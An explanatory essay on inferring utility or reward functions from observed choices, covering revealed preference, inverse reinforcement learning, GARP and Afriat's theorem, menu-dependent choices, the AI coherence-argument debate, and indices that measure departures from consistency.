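# Inferring a utility function from choices that do not fit one

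## How goals are inferred from choices

Economists, psychologists and AI researchers often have to infer the goals of an agent (a person, an animal, a household or a machine) from only a record of what it did. They usually look for a utility function, which assigns a number to each option, with higher numbers for options the agent prefers. They search for numbers that would make each recorded choice the best one available at the time. If the search succeeds, they treat the function as a description of the agent's goals and use it to predict what the agent will do when prices or rules change, or to build a machine that pursues the same goals.

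*Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) surveys the economic and machine-learning versions of the method and describes large applications of each. Economists estimated Danish households' car preferences under one of the world's highest new-car taxes, then computed the effects of other tax rates. In their model, a lower tax on new cars and a higher tax on petrol would leave most Danes better off, raise more revenue and cut emissions. Engineers working with Google Maps data fitted a route-preference function with 360 million parameters to 110 million trips, and its recommendations improved route quality by 16 to 24 per cent.

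### Utility functions

If a woman prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, the numbers 3, 2 and 1 represent her preferences, and so do 100, 2 and 1. Such a utility function is ordinal, which means that only the order of the numbers has meaning, not their size. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, in *Rationality, Preferences, and Utility Theory*, suggests picturing a sheet of lined paper on which the agent lists the options, with better ones higher up and equally good ones on the same line. Any numbering of the lines that rises towards the top is an ordinal utility function. The utility of tea is therefore its position in her ranking, so it is not an amount of pleasure and cannot be the reason she drinks tea.

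The list exists only if her preferences are complete and transitive. Complete means that every option has a line. Transitive means that if she prefers tea to coffee and coffee to water, she also prefers tea to water. If she strictly preferred water to tea instead, her preferences would form a cycle, and the number for tea would have to be larger than itself.

A cardinal utility function adds information about the gaps between options. Suppose someone offers the woman either a guaranteed coffee or a coin toss that gives her tea on heads and water on tails. If her utilities are 10 for tea, 6 for coffee and 0 for water, the toss is worth 5 on average and she should take the coffee. If her utility for coffee were 4 instead, she should take the toss, though her ranking of the three drinks would be the same. The zero and the unit of such a scale are still arbitrary, as they are for Celsius and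 Fahrenheit. Choices between guaranteed outcomes therefore yield a ranking at best. To learn how much more the agent likes one thing than another, an observer needs choices between gambles, or else an extra assumption about how the agent chooses.

### Samuelson and revealed preference

The economists who built the theory of demand in the 1870s used "utility" to mean pleasure, which nobody could observe. By the 1930s their successors had reduced utility to a ranking, but the ranking was still in the consumer's head. The economist Paul Samuelson (1938) thought this change did not go far enough. Once utility was discredited as psychology, explanations based on it were circular: the shopper bought the bread because it had more utility, and the evidence that it had more utility was that the shopper bought it. The newer theory relied on assumptions about indifference that introspection could support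 no better, and Samuelson found in it "vestigial traces of the utility concept". He proposed starting from the choice itself. *The Road to Rationalization*, Hands's history of consumer theory, gives the core of the idea as a kind of consistency: someone who chooses A when B is available will choose B only when A is not. A revealed preference is the preference that an observer attributes to an agent on this basis. According to Econlib's *Paul Anthony Samuelson*, he also wanted to tell from a consumer's purchases whether a change in prices had left the consumer better off.

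According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006), Samuelson wanted to define preference by choice and so do without mental states altogether, but most economists did not adopt his definition. They did keep the technique of inferring preferences from choices. Hausman's chapter contains one good reason to reject the definition. A person can prefer x to y and still take y because of a false belief about what is on offer. Choices depend on both preferences and beliefs, so an observer who infers a preference from a choice alone is assuming something about the person's beliefs.

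### Choices over time

Much behaviour comes in sequences, where one step matters mainly for what it makes possible later. Researchers model these sequences as Markov decision processes. A small example can introduce the parts of such a process.

A student has an exam tomorrow. The situations she can be in are the states: this evening, tomorrow prepared, tomorrow unprepared. This evening she has two actions, to revise or to watch a film. Revising leads to the prepared state and the film to the unprepared one (in general an action leads to each possible next state with some probability). Her policy is the rule that gives the action, or the probability of each action, that she takes in each state. The reward function is the counterpart of a utility function here: a number for each step, which the agent is taken to add up over time. Let revising have a reward of −1, the film +1, and the exam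 3 if she is prepared and 0 if she is not. Finally, a discount rate between 0 and 1, usually written γ, makes later rewards count for less, so that the total is

R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

With γ at 0.9, revising is worth −1 + 0.9 × 3 = 1.7 and the film is worth 1, so the best policy is to revise. Researchers write Q for these values, each of which is the total discounted reward an agent can expect if it takes a given action now and acts as well as possible afterwards.

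Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and searches, by trial and error, for a policy that collects as much reward as possible. Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) does the reverse, inferring a reward function from observed behaviour. Stuart Russell posed the problem in 1998, and *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (Ng and Russell, 2000) gave it its first formal treatment, for optimal behaviour. Ng and Russell had two motives, which Rawat and Rust quote. First, reinforcement learning might be a model of how people and animals learn, in which case a scientist would want to know what reward they are learning to collect. Second, engineers often cannot write down the reward for a task they want a machine to do well, such as cleaning a table, even when many people can demonstrate the task.

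Ng and Russell noted that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour, a problem they called degeneracy. A reward function that is zero everywhere makes every policy optimal, including the student's. Less trivially, she would also revise if she didn't care about the exam and simply enjoyed revising. To choose among the reward functions that fit, Ng and Russell used a heuristic that favours those under which the observed policy beats the alternatives by a wide margin. This works tolerably when the demonstrator acts optimally, but real demonstrations are noisy and sometimes bad, so the observed policy may not be the best one under the demonstrator's actual reward function.

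### The goal and the behavioural model

To infer the student's rewards from what she does on a given evening, the observer has to assume how those rewards lead to her choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, call this assumption the behavioural model. Every inference from choices to goals therefore involves both a goal and a behavioural model, and the observer sees only the behaviour that the two produce together. This holds for Samuelson's shopper too, whose behavioural model is that she always takes the best thing she can afford.

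Exact optimality is the sequential form of that assumption: the agent takes only actions with the highest Q. It is simple, and usually false of people, who make mistakes and have limited time and information. The commonest alternative is Boltzmann rationality. A Boltzmann-rational agent chooses each action with probability proportional to the exponential of beta times its value:

P(a in state s) = exp(β Q(s, a)) / Σ exp(β Q(s, a′))

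The sum in the denominator runs over all the actions a′ available in the state, so that the probabilities add up to one. Beta, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably the agent picks the better option. For the student, revising has a value of 1.7 and the alternative has a value of 1. With beta at 1, the exponentials are about 5.47 and 2.72, so she revises with probability 5.47 / 8.19, or 67 per cent. The probability rises to 97 per cent at a beta of 5 and falls to 50 per cent at a beta of zero. For a given beta, it depends only on the gap between the two values, so adding 10 to both would not change it.

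The observer's conclusion depends on the choice of model. Suppose an observer has records of 100 such evenings, and the student revised on 67 of them. An observer who assumes exact optimality must conclude that she is indifferent, since an optimal agent mixes two actions only when they are equally good. An observer who assumes Boltzmann rationality with a beta of 1 takes the logarithm of 67/33 and concludes that revising is worth about 0.7 more to her than the film. Boltzmann rationality is thus the extra assumption mentioned above, which lets the observer infer the size of a preference from choices without any gambling, based on how often the agent chooses the less preferred option. However, a gap of 0.07 and a beta of 10 would fit the same record equally well, so the observer has to get beta from somewhere else.

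The 33 evenings with the film also have two different explanations. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), who introduced a Bayesian form of IRL, start with a probability for each candidate reward function and revise it as they observe behaviour. They use the Boltzmann formula to calculate how likely the behaviour is under each candidate. Rawat and Rust read this as treating the randomness as error, so that the student chose the film by mistake on those evenings. Economists, who know the formula as the multinomial logit, generally derive it from tastes that the observer cannot see. In their account, the student always does what is best for her that evening, but on some evenings the film is one she has been waiting for, or she is too tired to revise. If the unseen part of her reward follows the extreme value distribution, which has a bell-like curve, the result is the same formula. Over long sequences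 the two explanations predict different behaviour, because an agent with changing tastes plans for the changes. In a case as short as the student's they give identical probabilities, so an observer could not tell from any record of her evenings whether she made 33 mistakes or none.

Most IRL algorithms model people as optimal, or as optimal with noise, though nobody believes that either model fully describes human behaviour. Skalse and Abate remark that a complete account of how preferences lead to behaviour would answer many of the main questions of cognitive science and psychology.

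### Existence, uniqueness and truth

When an observer reports that a utility function explains someone's choices, there are three separate questions: whether any function fits the choices, whether only one does, and whether the reported function describes what the person wants.

Suppose a man takes crisps from the office kitchen every afternoon, though there are apples beside them, and tells his colleagues that he wishes he could give crisps up. A utility function that assigns 1 to crisps and 0 to an apple fits his choices. Economists call choices rationalisable if they all maximise the same utility function. For purchases at varying prices, the Generalised Axiom of Revealed Preference (GARP) provides an exact test.

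More than one utility function fits the same choices. The function's scale is arbitrary, but a larger problem arises if the observer considers other models of behaviour. Suppose a man passes over an apple for something else every afternoon. He may prefer the other option, or he may prefer the apple but give in to habit or craving each time. A quantity is identifiable if unlimited data of the given kind would determine it. The man's preference is not identifiable here, because even ten more years of afternoons in the same kitchen would not decide between the two accounts.

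The obvious utility function ranks the crisps first, but he says he does not. He could be wrong about himself, or saying what he thinks his colleagues would like to hear, so we cannot tell from his word alone whether he wants them. Still, the function's perfect fit to his choices is no reason to overrule him, because the rival account fits them perfectly too.

If no utility function fits a person's choices, that is only weak evidence that she has no goal. The woman with the drinks, for example, has a settled ranking. But if she misreads a label one morning and takes water when she could have had tea, her recorded choices may form a cycle, and no function that ranks the three drinks strictly will fit them.

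An observer can also make assumptions that leave only one possible reward function, and that function can still be wrong. Rawat and Rust discuss the common practice in economics of fixing in advance the reward of one action in every state. If the discount rate, the workings of the environment and the amount of randomness are also known, exactly one reward function fits the behaviour. Suppose an observer of the student fixes the reward of the film at zero, and that of the exam at zero however well she has prepared. The only reward function left gives revising +0.7. It reproduces her 67 per cent exactly, but it describes a student who likes revising, when in fact she dislikes it and does it for the exam. If the exam is cancelled, the observer still predicts that she will revise on 67 per cent of evenings. Under her real rewards, which are now −1 for revising and 1 for the film, she will revise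 on only 12 per cent. Rawat and Rust point out that an observer can fit any agent's behaviour exactly, whatever its real goals, by setting the reward of each action to the logarithm of the probability with which the agent takes it.

How much this matters depends on what the function is for. Skalse and Abate distinguish imitating someone from understanding what they want. For imitation, the inferred preferences need not be the person's real ones, as long as they help to copy the behaviour. For understanding, they must be real. A supplier restocking the office kitchen can use the function that puts crisps first to decide what to order, but a doctor whom the man has asked for help can't rely on it, even though both have the same record of his afternoons.

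## Choices that no utility function fits

Suppose a woman chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A. No utility function fits these choices, because it would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A). Recording more of her choices would not help, because a function that fits the longer record would also have to fit these three.

For strict preferences among finitely many options, only cycles prevent a utility function from fitting the choices. If the record contains no cycle of any length, at least one option never lost to another. (Otherwise an observer could keep moving from each option to one that beat it, and would eventually return to an option already visited, which would make a cycle.) The observer writes an unbeaten option on the highest free line of Hausman's sheet of paper, crosses it out of the record, and repeats the step with the remaining options. Numbering the lines from the bottom up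 gives a utility function.

If A is at least as good as B and B is at least as good as A, the two comparisons form a cycle, but a ranking can still fit them by treating A and B as tied. Suzumura proved in 1976 that a set of comparisons fits into some complete and transitive ranking exactly when no cycle among them contains a strict comparison, a result that Bossert and Suzumura (2008) restate in *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*.

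The woman's cycle therefore rules out a utility function only if at least one of her choices shows a strict preference. If each choice shows only that the option she chose is at least as good as the other, then u(A) = u(B) = u(C) fits her cycle. The observer needs a reason to think that she was not indifferent. An observer who sees only her choices among the three options has to assume this or look for a sign of it, such as her paying to swap one option for another. When the choices are purchases, the prices provide the reason.

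### Purchases and GARP

A shopper buys rice and lentils by weight. Her basket is (kilos of rice, kilos of lentils), and prices are in pounds per kilo, in the same order. On Monday the prices are (1, 2) and she buys (1, 2). On Thursday the prices are (2, 1) and she buys (2, 1).

| | Cost of (1, 2) | Cost of (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Monday, prices (1, 2) | £5 (bought) | £4 |
| Thursday, prices (2, 1) | £4 | £5 (bought) |

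On Monday she could have bought Thursday's basket and spent the remaining £1 on more rice. If more food is better, that larger basket is better than Thursday's, but she chose Monday's basket instead. Monday's basket must therefore be strictly better than Thursday's. By the same reasoning, her choice on Thursday implies that Thursday's basket is strictly better than Monday's. No utility function that rises with the amount of food can fit both choices.

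Suppose a consumer buys basket xₜ at prices pₜ on occasion t, and let pₜ·y be the cost of a basket y at those prices. The basket xₜ is directly revealed preferred to y if pₜ·y ≤ pₜ·xₜ, meaning the consumer could have bought y without spending more. The preference is strict if pₜ·y < pₜ·xₜ. If a chain of direct comparisons leads from xₜ to y, then xₜ is indirectly revealed preferred to y, even if the consumer never had the chance to choose between the two. GARP requires that if xₜ is revealed preferred to xₛ, directly or indirectly, then xₛ is not strictly and directly revealed preferred to xₜ. According to Polisson and Quah (2024), in *Rationalizability, Cost-Rationalizability, and Afriat's Efficiency Index*, the name comes from Hal Varian (1982), and Sydney Afriat had earlier called an equivalent condition cyclical consistency.

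The assumption that more is better cannot be dropped entirely, because a constant utility function rationalises any purchases, as Dziewulski, Lanier and Quah (2024) point out in *Revealed preference and revealed preference cycles*. The test needs local non-satiation, which means that close to any basket there is another that the consumer likes better. If goods are sold only in whole packets, the money left over may not buy anything, and Dziewulski and colleagues report that a utility maximiser can then violate GARP. The problem disappears if the consumer can spend the change on at least one good sold in any quantity, even one that the observer does not see.

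### Afriat's theorem

A consumer who maximises a utility function of this kind always satisfies GARP, since a cycle with a strict step would make the utility of some basket greater than itself. Afriat proved in 1967 that the converse also holds. For any finite list of purchases, these four statements are equivalent:

1. Some locally non-satiated preference ranking rationalises the purchases.
2. The purchases satisfy GARP.
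3. There are numbers uₜ and positive numbers λₜ, one of each for every purchase, such that uₛ ≤ uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) for every pair of purchases s and t.
4. Some continuous, concave and strictly increasing utility function rationalises the purchases.

In the third statement, uₜ is the utility of the basket bought on occasion t, and λₜ is roughly what an extra pound was worth to the consumer on that occasion. The term pₜ·(xₛ − xₜ) is the extra money that basket s would have cost at the prices of occasion t. The inequality means that basket s can be better than basket t by at most what that extra money was worth. If basket s would have been cheaper, the term is negative, and basket s has to be worse than basket t by at least what the saving was worth.

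Most of the proof is short. The fourth statement implies the first, because a strictly increasing function is locally non-satiated, and the first implies GARP by the argument about cycles. The hard step is deriving the numbers from GARP. An observer can choose them one purchase at a time, as Dziewulski and colleagues do in their proof. One way is to start with the baskets that rank highest in the revealed preferences and work down, giving tied baskets the same utility. Each new basket gets a utility low enough to satisfy the inequalities that cap it. When the consumer bought the new basket, every earlier one was too expensive (otherwise the new basket would rank at least level with one of them), so a large enough λ satisfies the remaining inequalities.

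To get from the numbers to a utility function, let

U(x) = the smallest, over all purchases t, of uₜ + λₜ pₜ·(x − xₜ)

Each purchase contributes a flat sloping surface, and U at each point is the height of the lowest one. U rises with every good because all the prices and all the λ's are positive. The inequalities guarantee that U(xₜ) = uₜ. Any basket x that the consumer could have afforded on occasion t has pₜ·(x − xₜ) ≤ 0, so surface t is at most uₜ there, and so is U. So no basket the consumer could have afforded on that occasion has a higher U than the one they bought.

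For the shopper, the two inequalities are u₂ ≤ u₁ − λ₁ and u₁ ≤ u₂ − λ₂. Adding them gives λ₁ + λ₂ ≤ 0, which is impossible for positive numbers. Now suppose that her neighbour buys the same two baskets on opposite days: (2, 1) on Monday and (1, 2) on Thursday, for £4 each time. The basket he passed over would have cost £5 on each day, so his purchases reveal no preference between the two. Setting both u's to 0 and both λ's to 1 satisfies the inequalities, and the construction gives

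U(rice, lentils) = min(rice + 2 × lentils, 2 × rice + lentils) − 4

The neighbour's record also restricts what he can do next. Suppose that on Saturday both foods cost £1 a kilo and he spends £3. If he bought 2.5 kilos of rice and 0.5 of lentils, he would be choosing that basket when (2, 1) cost the same. But on Monday he bought (2, 1) for £4 when the new basket would have cost £3.50, so the two purchases would form a cycle with a strict step. Any amount of rice above 2 kilos or below 1 would also create such a cycle. If a single utility function explains all three purchases, he will buy between 1 and 2 kilos of rice. The function above puts the amount at exactly 1.5, but other functions that fit his record give other amounts in that range. Afriat's theorem can show that a fitting function exists, but it doesn't identify which one is his.

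The theorem is useful in practice because its third statement is a linear programming problem, which a computer can solve quickly. Checking a record therefore does not require a search through possible utility functions. The theorem also shows that if any locally non-satiated ranking fits a finite record of purchases, a continuous, concave utility function fits it too, so no such record could show that a consumer's utility lacks those properties.

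Polisson and Quah offer another way to interpret a violation by showing that a consumer satisfies GARP exactly when some well-behaved utility function makes every basket the cheapest way of reaching its own level of utility. The shopper fails this test whatever her tastes. One of her two baskets is at least as good as the other, so on the day she bought the other one she paid £5 when £4 would have bought something no worse. But the test covers each occasion separately. In their example, a consumer buys (1, 1) at prices (1, 1) and (2, 2) at prices (2, 2). Swapping the baskets between the two dates would cut the total bill from 10 to 8, the same saving the shopper could have made by swapping hers. This consumer still satisfies GARP, and perhaps bought more at the higher prices because the larger basket was for a festival. Long records of choices seldom satisfy GARP exactly, and when they don't,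 economists usually measure the size of the violation.

### Choices that depend on the menu

The conclusion about the shopper depends on treating identical baskets on Monday and Thursday as the same option. If she had guests on Monday who love lentils, she might have been choosing between baskets for guests that day and baskets for herself on Thursday. No option would then appear twice in her record, so her choices could not form a cycle.

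In *Internal Consistency of Choice* (1993), the economist Amartya Sen argued that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the chooser's objectives, values or norms. In his best-known example, a dinner guest politely declines the last apple in the basket but would have taken one if there had been two. She prefers taking nothing to taking an apple in the first case and the reverse in the second, so no utility function over those options fits both choices. Her behaviour still makes sense, because taking an apple leaves everyone else without one only when it is the last.

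*Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory* (Mamou, 2018) turns the example into a cycle. A guest chooses a big apple over an orange and an orange over a small apple. When offered the two apples, the guest takes the small one and leaves the big one for the host.

Another of Sen's cases involves information rather than manners. A man accepts an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but he would have stayed at home if the acquaintance had offered a choice of tea or cocaine. He would learn from the longer menu what sort of house it is, so tea there would no longer be the same prospect. Bossert and Suzumura show that a single ranking of consequences can account for both choices: tea in a house presumed free of cocaine is best, then staying at home, then tea in a house where people take cocaine, then cocaine. When the invitation is only for tea, he doesn't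 know which kind of house it is and takes the chance.

Bossert and Suzumura propose a repair for the apple example that leaves the options as they are. The observer lists what a norm forbids on each menu, then asks only whether the person chose the best of what was left. Since the norm forbids taking the last apple, the guest's choice of nothing reveals no preference between nothing and an apple, and the conflict disappears. Their definition requires only that the norm leave something to choose. An observer could therefore explain any choices by supposing a norm that forbids, on every menu, everything the person did not take. The repair can rule choices out only if the observer learns about the norm from a source other than the choices it is meant to explain, as Sen said an observer would need to.

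### Which differences count

The philosopher John Broome asked how far such redescription may go. *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes* (Filipović, 2024) recounts his example of a man called Maurice. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, because cities bore him. He prefers Rome to mountaineering, because mountains frighten him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because turning down the mountains would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle, though each has an intelligible reason. The cycle disappears if staying at home counts as two outcomes, one cowardly and one not. Maurice then ranks staying at home without cowardice first and staying at home out of cowardice last.

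Anyone's cyclic choices can be redescribed in the same way. Suppose we split A into "A when the alternative is B" and "A when the alternative is C" for the woman who chose A over B, B over C and C over A. Her ranking is then transitive, with A-with-B first, followed by B, C and A-with-C. Filipović does the same for an investor called Herb, who cares only about returns but dislikes Fiat shares when the alternative is Volkswagen and not when it is Renault. Herb's cycle looks like simple confusion, but redescription makes it transitive as easily as Maurice's, so transitivity rules out nothing if every redescription is allowed.

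Broome proposed counting two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. Cowardice would qualify, so Maurice's two ways of staying home can count as separate outcomes, but Herb has no comparable difference to cite. Filipović objects that the rule soon becomes circular. Suppose Maurice would spend his time at home watching a documentary about mountains, and would feel silly doing so after refusing to climb one. To decide whether "home, feeling silly" is a separate outcome, we have to know whether it is rational for him to mind feeling silly, which is much the same as the original question of whether his preferences are rational. It is also hard to see why feeling silly should count if Herb's dislike does not.

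James Dreier suggested asking Maurice instead. His preferences are in order if he cares about the relation between staying at home and the trip he turned down, but not if he had just failed to notice the cycle. Dreier's test relies on comparisons that no one can face, such as one between mountaineering and staying at home when the alternative was Rome. Mamou objects that someone could have the same cycle for a different, equally good reason and still give the wrong answer to the comparison that clears Maurice. In Mamou's view, decision theory starts from the assumption that a description of the options captures everything relevant to the agent, and provides no way to check whether it does. Filipović would rather leave the options undivided and accept that rationality does not require transitivity in every kind of decision.

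Broome and his critics ask what is rational, but an observer who wants to predict Maurice's choices can judge a redescription by whether it extends to new cases. If Maurice is offered a choice between staying at home and a weekend in Paris, an observer who has labelled "home" only by the alternatives seen so far has no utility for "home when the alternative is Paris". But an observer who knows that Maurice is afraid of seeming a coward can predict that he will stay at home, because turning down Paris would not look cowardly. Similarly, an observer who knows why the guest left the last apple can expect her to leave the last biscuit.

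### Utility over whole histories

In debates about advanced AI, this kind of redescription has been taken to its limit. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI researcher, argued that sufficiently optimised agents will appear coherent to us, meaning that we should not expect to be able to predict any violation of the axioms of expected utility. Violations waste resources, and strong optimisation would remove such waste if it were easy to find. Another researcher, Rohin Shah, replied that any behaviour maximises some utility function, so the conclusion is empty. The argument goes like this:

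1. A utility function may assign its numbers to whole histories, each of which is a complete account of how the world goes from beginning to end, including everything the agent does.
2. Whatever the agent has done so far, there is a set of histories in which it does exactly that.
3. Some utility function assigns 1 to every history in that set and 0 to all others.
4. No history has a utility above 1, so the agent has maximised this function.

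*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* adds the premise that some behaviour is not directed at any goal. A robot that only twitches at random would be an example. It follows that an agent can maximise a utility function without having a goal in the ordinary sense.

The first premise is the one to question. Richard Ngo, in *Coherent behaviour in the real world is an incoherent concept* (2019), considered what happens if utility functions may apply only to states of the world at a single moment. His example is a traveller who goes from San Francisco to San Jose, then to Berkeley, then back to San Francisco, paying $50 for each trip. If the options are cities, the traveller has paid $150 to end up at the starting point, and no utility function fits. If the options are whole histories, a utility function can fit, because the traveller may like making the round trip.

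Ngo objected that no theorem requires the restriction to states, and that it excludes ordinary goals, such as writing a book that someone will read every year for a thousand years, because no single moment contains enough information to show whether the author succeeded. The restriction also fails to show that the traveller is inconsistent. The traveller returns to San Francisco older, perhaps sunburnt, and with memories of the trip. Strictly speaking, that is a new state, so the traveller has not gone in a circle. Ngo later lost confidence in the post's exact definitions but stood by its main point. We call the traveller inconsistent because we ignore sunburn and memories, although the mathematics does not require us to.

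An agent could still have cyclical preferences among histories. But it lives through only one history, so nothing it did could reveal the cycle.

Because a function of this kind can be built to fit any choices, it doesn't help an observer predict the next one. After Thursday, it gives a utility of 1 to every history in which the shopper bought those two baskets, whether she buys rice, lentils or nothing on Saturday. The observer could instead give a utility of 1 only to histories in which she follows her actual policy to the end. That function would predict Saturday's basket correctly, but the observer would already have to know what she was going to buy in order to write it down. The neighbour's function over baskets, by contrast, could have failed to fit his first two purchases. Because it does fit them, the observer can use it to narrow his third to between 1 and 2 kilos of rice.

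The replies to Shah accept most of this. The *Comment* calls the argument technically sound but holds that it misses an important connection between coherence and goal-directed behaviour. Grace (2021), in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, argues that agents have incentives to become more coherent. For instance, a traveller who wants to keep the $150 has a reason to stop going in circles. Something similar may be true of a machine whose trainers grade it on results, since circular routes would usually score worse than direct ones. This is a good reason to expect capable agents not to waste money in obvious ways, but it depends on an added fact about what the traveller or the trainers care about. That fact makes the two visits to San Francisco count as the same outcome, and Shah argued only that the mathematics alone does not supply it.

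Whether any utility function fits a set of choices therefore always depends on how the options are described. The claim that none fits can still be true and informative. If more food is better, no function over baskets of rice and lentils fits the shopper's two purchases, and an observer who wants to use such a function has to deal with the mismatch. A function over baskets and days does fit them, but the observer can't use it to predict what she will buy on Saturday.

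## Measuring how far choices depart from a utility function

The shopper's two purchases violate GARP, but so would a year of consistent purchases with one mistake, such as picking up the wrong bag. GARP alone does not distinguish the two cases. Economists have several indices that measure the size of a violation, and the same set of choices can score almost perfectly on one and poorly on another.

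### Three indices

The most widely used measure is the critical cost efficiency index (CCEI), which Afriat proposed in 1973. The shopper spent £5 on Monday, so an observer who applies GARP concludes that she likes Monday's basket at least as much as every basket that cost £5 or less. A more cautious observer could draw that conclusion only for baskets that cost £4.50 or less, which is 90 per cent of what she spent. Let e be this fraction. As e falls, the observer draws fewer conclusions and finds fewer cycles. The CCEI is the highest e at which no violations remain (strictly, the upper limit of such values), so a record that satisfies GARP has a CCEI of 1.

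On each day, the basket the shopper passed over cost £4, or 80 per cent of her spending. At any e above 0.8, the two comparisons still show strict preferences that contradict each other. At 0.8 the limit is exactly £4, so each comparison shows only that she likes one basket at least as much as the other. Both can be true if she likes the baskets equally, so her CCEI is 0.8.

Houtman and Maks (1985) counted choices instead of money. Their index is the largest share of the choices that together satisfy GARP. The shopper's two purchases satisfy GARP only if either one is dropped, so her score is 0.5.

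The money pump index, which Echenique, Lee and Shum introduced in 2011, is the share of her spending that a trader could extract from her. The trader buys Monday's basket at Thursday's prices for £4 and sells it to her at Monday's prices for £5. The trader also buys Thursday's basket at Monday's prices for £4 and sells it to her at Thursday's prices for £5. With Monday as occasion 1 and Thursday as occasion 2, the index is

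[p₁·(x₁ − x₂) + p₂·(x₂ − x₁)] / (p₁·x₁ + p₂·x₂) = (1 + 1) / 10 = 0.2

A score of zero here means the choices are perfectly consistent. When a longer record contains several violations, *How General Are Measures of Choice Consistency?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2025) takes the average over the pairs of choices that contradict each other.

A violation is small under the CCEI if a small reduction in e removes it, no matter how often the person repeats it. Someone who overspends by a penny on half of all purchases can have a CCEI close to 1 and a Houtman-Maks score close to 0.5. Someone who makes one absurd purchase in fifty has a Houtman-Maks score of at least 0.98, but may have a very low CCEI.

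The money pump index measures the size of a violation by how much a trader could earn from it, and every step of the cycle adds to the trader's profit. The CCEI depends only on the step that is easiest to remove. *On the Meaning of the Critical Cost Efficiency Index* (Echenique, 2021) gives the example of a consumer who spends £1 on each of two occasions, when the other basket would have cost 50p the first time and 80p the second. The CCEI is 0.8, the same as the shopper's, because removing the second comparison is enough to break the cycle. The trader would earn 50p from the first step and 20p from the second. The consumer spent £2 in total, so the money pump index is 0.35.

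The CCEI can be 1 even when choices violate GARP. Suppose the shopper had bought (3, 1) on Thursday for £7. Her purchases would then violate GARP, but that basket would have cost exactly £5 on Monday, so any e below 1 removes the comparison and breaks the cycle.

The indices mostly rank people similarly by consistency. Chen and colleagues computed these three indices and a fourth one for 1,055 people, using choices made in an experiment and in a supermarket, and the correlations between pairs of indices averaged 0.81.

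### What a score of 0.8 means

Economists often describe a CCEI of 0.8 as a waste of 20 per cent of the consumer's income. Echenique objects that waste implies a goal the consumer could have reached for less money, and that goal is unclear when no utility function fits the choices. One possible goal is to end up with the same baskets. The shopper would have saved £2 out of £10 by swapping her baskets between the two days, which matches her CCEI of 0.8. But the consumer who spent £1 on each occasion also has a CCEI of 0.8, and would have saved 35 per cent by swapping.

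Polisson and Quah defend the CCEI by supposing that consumers have a different goal, which is to reach a level of utility that may vary from one occasion to the next. If a consumer's CCEI is 0.8, there is a well-behaved utility function under which they could not have saved much more than 20 per cent of their spending on any occasion and still reached the utility of the basket they bought. Under every well-behaved function, they could have saved about 20 per cent or more on at least one occasion.

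The neighbour's utility function, min(rice + 2 × lentils, 2 × rice + lentils) − 4, gives both of the shopper's baskets a utility of 0. She spent £5 each day but could have reached that utility for £4. The function that fits the neighbour exactly therefore also fits the shopper, with an efficiency of 80 per cent on each day. Polisson and Quah add that a researcher usually sees only part of a person's spending, such as groceries. A sensible consumer would want to buy groceries cheaply to have more money for everything else, so cost efficiency is a reasonable standard even when nobody has fixed the grocery budget.

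The two sides are close on this point. Echenique recommends Polisson and Quah's wording and objects to the looser talk of wasted income in applied work. The CCEI sets a limit on the overspending, and the consumer may have been perfectly efficient on most occasions. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026), a study of choice under uncertainty, likewise describes a subject as leaving "up to" the fraction 1 − CCEI of each budget on the table.

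They disagree more about using the index to rank people. Echenique imagines consumers who alternate between two sets of tastes when they shop. The further apart the two sets are, the less stable the consumer. In an example with four goods, Alice is more stable than Bob by this standard, but her CCEI is lower, at about 0.42 compared with about 0.50 for Bob.

That result depends on how we measure the distance between tastes. Echenique uses the straight-line distance between the shares of the budget each self spends on each good. But Alice's Jekyll and Hyde buy almost entirely different goods, and so do Bob's. If we instead measure the share of the budget that moves to other goods when one self replaces the other, Alice and Bob are equally unstable.

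Another of Echenique's examples is more convincing, because it relies on how often the tastes change. There are two goods, and the consumer has £1 to spend in each period. In odd periods the first good costs a third of a pound and the second costs £1. In even periods both cost 50p. Hyde spends 10 per cent of the money on the first good and Jekyll spends 90 per cent. Bob alternates between them, while Alice is Hyde for nine periods and Jekyll in the tenth. Both have a CCEI of 0.8. If Alice had spent all her money on the first good in the tenth period, her CCEI would have fallen to 0.67, and Bob, who changes tastes every period, would have ranked above her. The Houtman-Maks index gives the more natural order, with 0.9 for Alice and 0.5 for Bob.

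Dembo (2019), in *Rationality and Error in Individual Choice Data*, objects to both indices on statistical grounds. Dembo treats the record as a sample of choices by a person who usually picks the truly best option but with probability π picks at random, and wants to estimate π. If π is above zero, a violation is almost certain with enough choices. The CCEI depends heavily on the worst errors, so it tends to fall as the record gets longer, even though the person has not changed. The Houtman-Maks index underestimates π because it misses errors that don't create a cycle.

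Dembo built an estimator that tries to correct for the uncounted errors and applied it to 47 people who had each made 50 investment choices in a laboratory. For the middle half of them, the estimated error rate was between 5 and 14.5 per cent. The correction requires an assumption about where errors fall on the budget line. Even with the correction, estimates in simulations were somewhat low, averaging 27 per cent when the true rate was 30. The model suits accidental errors better than changing tastes, and Alice and Bob would need a different one. But Dembo's model gives an observer an error rate that does not change just because the record gets longer.

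### Could a random chooser have passed?

The neighbour, who bought the same two baskets on opposite days, has a CCEI of 1. This score is weaker evidence of stable preferences if someone without them would also have been likely to get it. Bronars (1987) proposed estimating that likelihood by simulating shoppers who pick a point on each budget line at random. The share of these shoppers who violate GARP is the power of the test.

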